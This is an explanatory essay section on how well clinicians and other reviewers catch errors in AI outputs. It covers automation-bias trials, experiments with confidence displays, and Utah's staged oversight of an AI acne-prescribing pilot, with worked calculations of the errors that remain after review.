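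Newer models aren't necessarily better at rejecting false medical claims in a question. Respan (2026), an AI vendor, describes a study in which researchers planted such a claim in the prompt. GPT-5 accepted it 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

### How many errors are left after review?

Most organisations rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers find and correct 60% of the errors:

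errors left = 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 8

This assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. If they wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct outputs, they add about 10 errors, leaving about 18 after review, barely fewer than the original 20.

Good review also lowers how confident a model must be before it answers. If a pharmacist catches 60% of wrong doses before they reach the patient, the average harm from a wrong answer falls from 99 to about 40, and the required confidence falls from 99% to 97.5%. A hospital that overestimates its reviewers will therefore let the model answer questions it should have declined.

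### Do reviewers catch the errors?

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study published in September 2026 in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated cases. They detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. At a catch rate of 15.8%, about 17 of the 20 errors would remain.

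Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. Half of them received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

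| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Those averages include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in first-choice diagnoses. The trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because it had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT. Some of the loss may just come from not getting the help that the other group received.

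In *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026), 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5 Thinking. Two made accurate claims, and two made false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%).

Yesil concludes that the doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. The 20-point gap between the two rates is not negligible, although the study was small enough that it could be due to chance. Even a real gap of that size would give little protection in practice. If 5% of the abstracts a doctor reads are false, about 3.8% of those the doctor would act on are false. The doctors also had only the text to go by, so the study tests whether they can recognise a false claim by reading it, not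 whether they would find it by looking up the original research.

Rare errors may be even harder to catch. When 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer sees 49 right ones for every wrong one and gets used to agreeing. The mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. The wrong suggestions that came later misled many of the radiologists. Workload also makes errors harder to catch. As the US healthcare research agency AHRQ points out, hospitals often introduce AI tools to save clinicians effort, and clinicians who review every output carefully lose much of that saving.

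Disagreeing with the system can also bring the reviewer extra work and a risk of blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must write extra documentation and justify doing nothing, and they will be open to blame if the tool is right. A doctor might therefore order the biopsy without believing the tool, and no explanation of its output would change that.

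People who find an error in AI-written material may still not check the rest. In *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, 54.2% of respondents said they would continue using AI-written material after finding one invented reference in it. Only 26.5% said they would check everything else.

### What kind of doubt helps people decide?

If reviewers can't check everything equally carefully, the system could show them which parts most need checking. A standing warning is the easiest way to show doubt, but it is the same for every answer. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong didn't meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. The students already gave its advice little weight, so the warnings may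 have had little room to reduce its influence.

An overall accuracy figure has the same weakness. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the 272-participant experiment that Wang applies to physicians. The participants, US adults recruited online, used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups had help from a predictive model (not a language model) that was right 80% of the time.

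| Help | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, plus a statement that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, plus the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, plus the model's accuracy on similar people and overall | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown accuracy on similar cases or simple confidence scores did significantly better than people without help. Wang stresses the value of showing accuracy on similar cases, but the confidence scores did just as well. Both displays change from case to case. Both groups also averaged more than the 80% the model achieved alone, which is rare in experiments of this kind, though the margins were small.

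Both displays could mislead people. The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the predictions. The researchers had chosen these eight so that the display showed appropriate doubt about four and too much confidence about the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who saw either display followed wrong predictions less often when the display showed doubt, but more often when it showed too much confidence. Wang describes showing accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues found slightly less over-reliance with this approach than with confidence scores in such cases, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

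*Show me the evidence* tested whether putting doubt into words works better than giving a number. In the study, 208 crowdworkers judged eight claims with the help of a mid-sized language model. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The model called this false with 31% certainty. Some participants saw an explanation of the model's certainty, which pointed out where the evidence conflicted or agreed. Others saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third group saw only the verdict and the percentage. All participants could open two pieces of evidence, then either use the model's verdict or ask for more research.

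| Used the model's verdict | Doubt explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| When it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants relied on the model more when its stated certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%), so the certainty figure may have influenced them even though the explanation of it didn't. Some found the explanations of doubt confusing. Both kinds of explanation also seem to have replaced some checking, because 83% of the group without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with one.

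Neither experiment shows what a doctor or caseworker would do. The participants had no special knowledge of the task. Those judging incomes were also told after every answer whether they were right, so they could learn how much to trust the display. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a caseworker may never hear what happened to a family.

Some direct evidence comes from professionals. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light and a score averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families. These physicians did 7.6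 percentage points better than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial didn't test the parts separately. Going by the income experiment, the light for each case probably helped more than the general accuracy figure. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted the errors and the three rating models were unlikely to make the same ones. Real mistakes can be harder to detect this way. Bolla and colleagues found that different models often give the same answer, and a light based on other models will stay green when they all make the same mistake.

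The colours used to show confidence should depend on the setting as well as on the model. An answer with a 90% chance of being right should be green if it is a hint for a practice exercise, but red if it is a drug dose. It would also help to give the reason for the doubt when somebody can act on it. For example, a doctor can act on "Kidney test is a year old" but not on "72% confident".

### Checking in stages: Utah's acne prescriptions

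A pilot in Utah relies more on physicians' checks than on explanation. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

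The short list provides much of the protection by limiting how severe a mistake can be. Most patients can also see whether their skin is getting better, and can stop using a cream that irritates it. These safeguards work even if nobody understands how the model chose the cream.

The stages also provide only limited evidence about the error rate. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%, or about 1% if physicians notice only 60% of errors. The stages protect small groups of patients even less. If one patient in 50 is pregnant and the system handles pregnancy badly, the problem could appear in only about two of the first 100 patients.

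The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it protects patients as a group but gives individuals no reasons for their own case. Someone with a bad reaction to a cream gains nothing from learning that 99% of sampled prescriptions were fine, and the weekly sample probably won't include theirs. This seems tolerable for acne, where the patient can go to a doctor and start again, but it would not be for a stopped food benefit. Monitoring might show that a county wrongly refuses 5% of claims, but applicants wouldn't learn from it which fact to dispute.

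Giving individual reasons can also reveal mistakes that a sample misses, since the person concerned often knows facts that the reviewer doesn't. An applicant knows whether they earned the income stated in the letter. Even the acne patient could help if the prescription came with a line such as "Not pregnant, no known allergies", because a patient who is allergic to an ingredient could correct the record before using the medicine.
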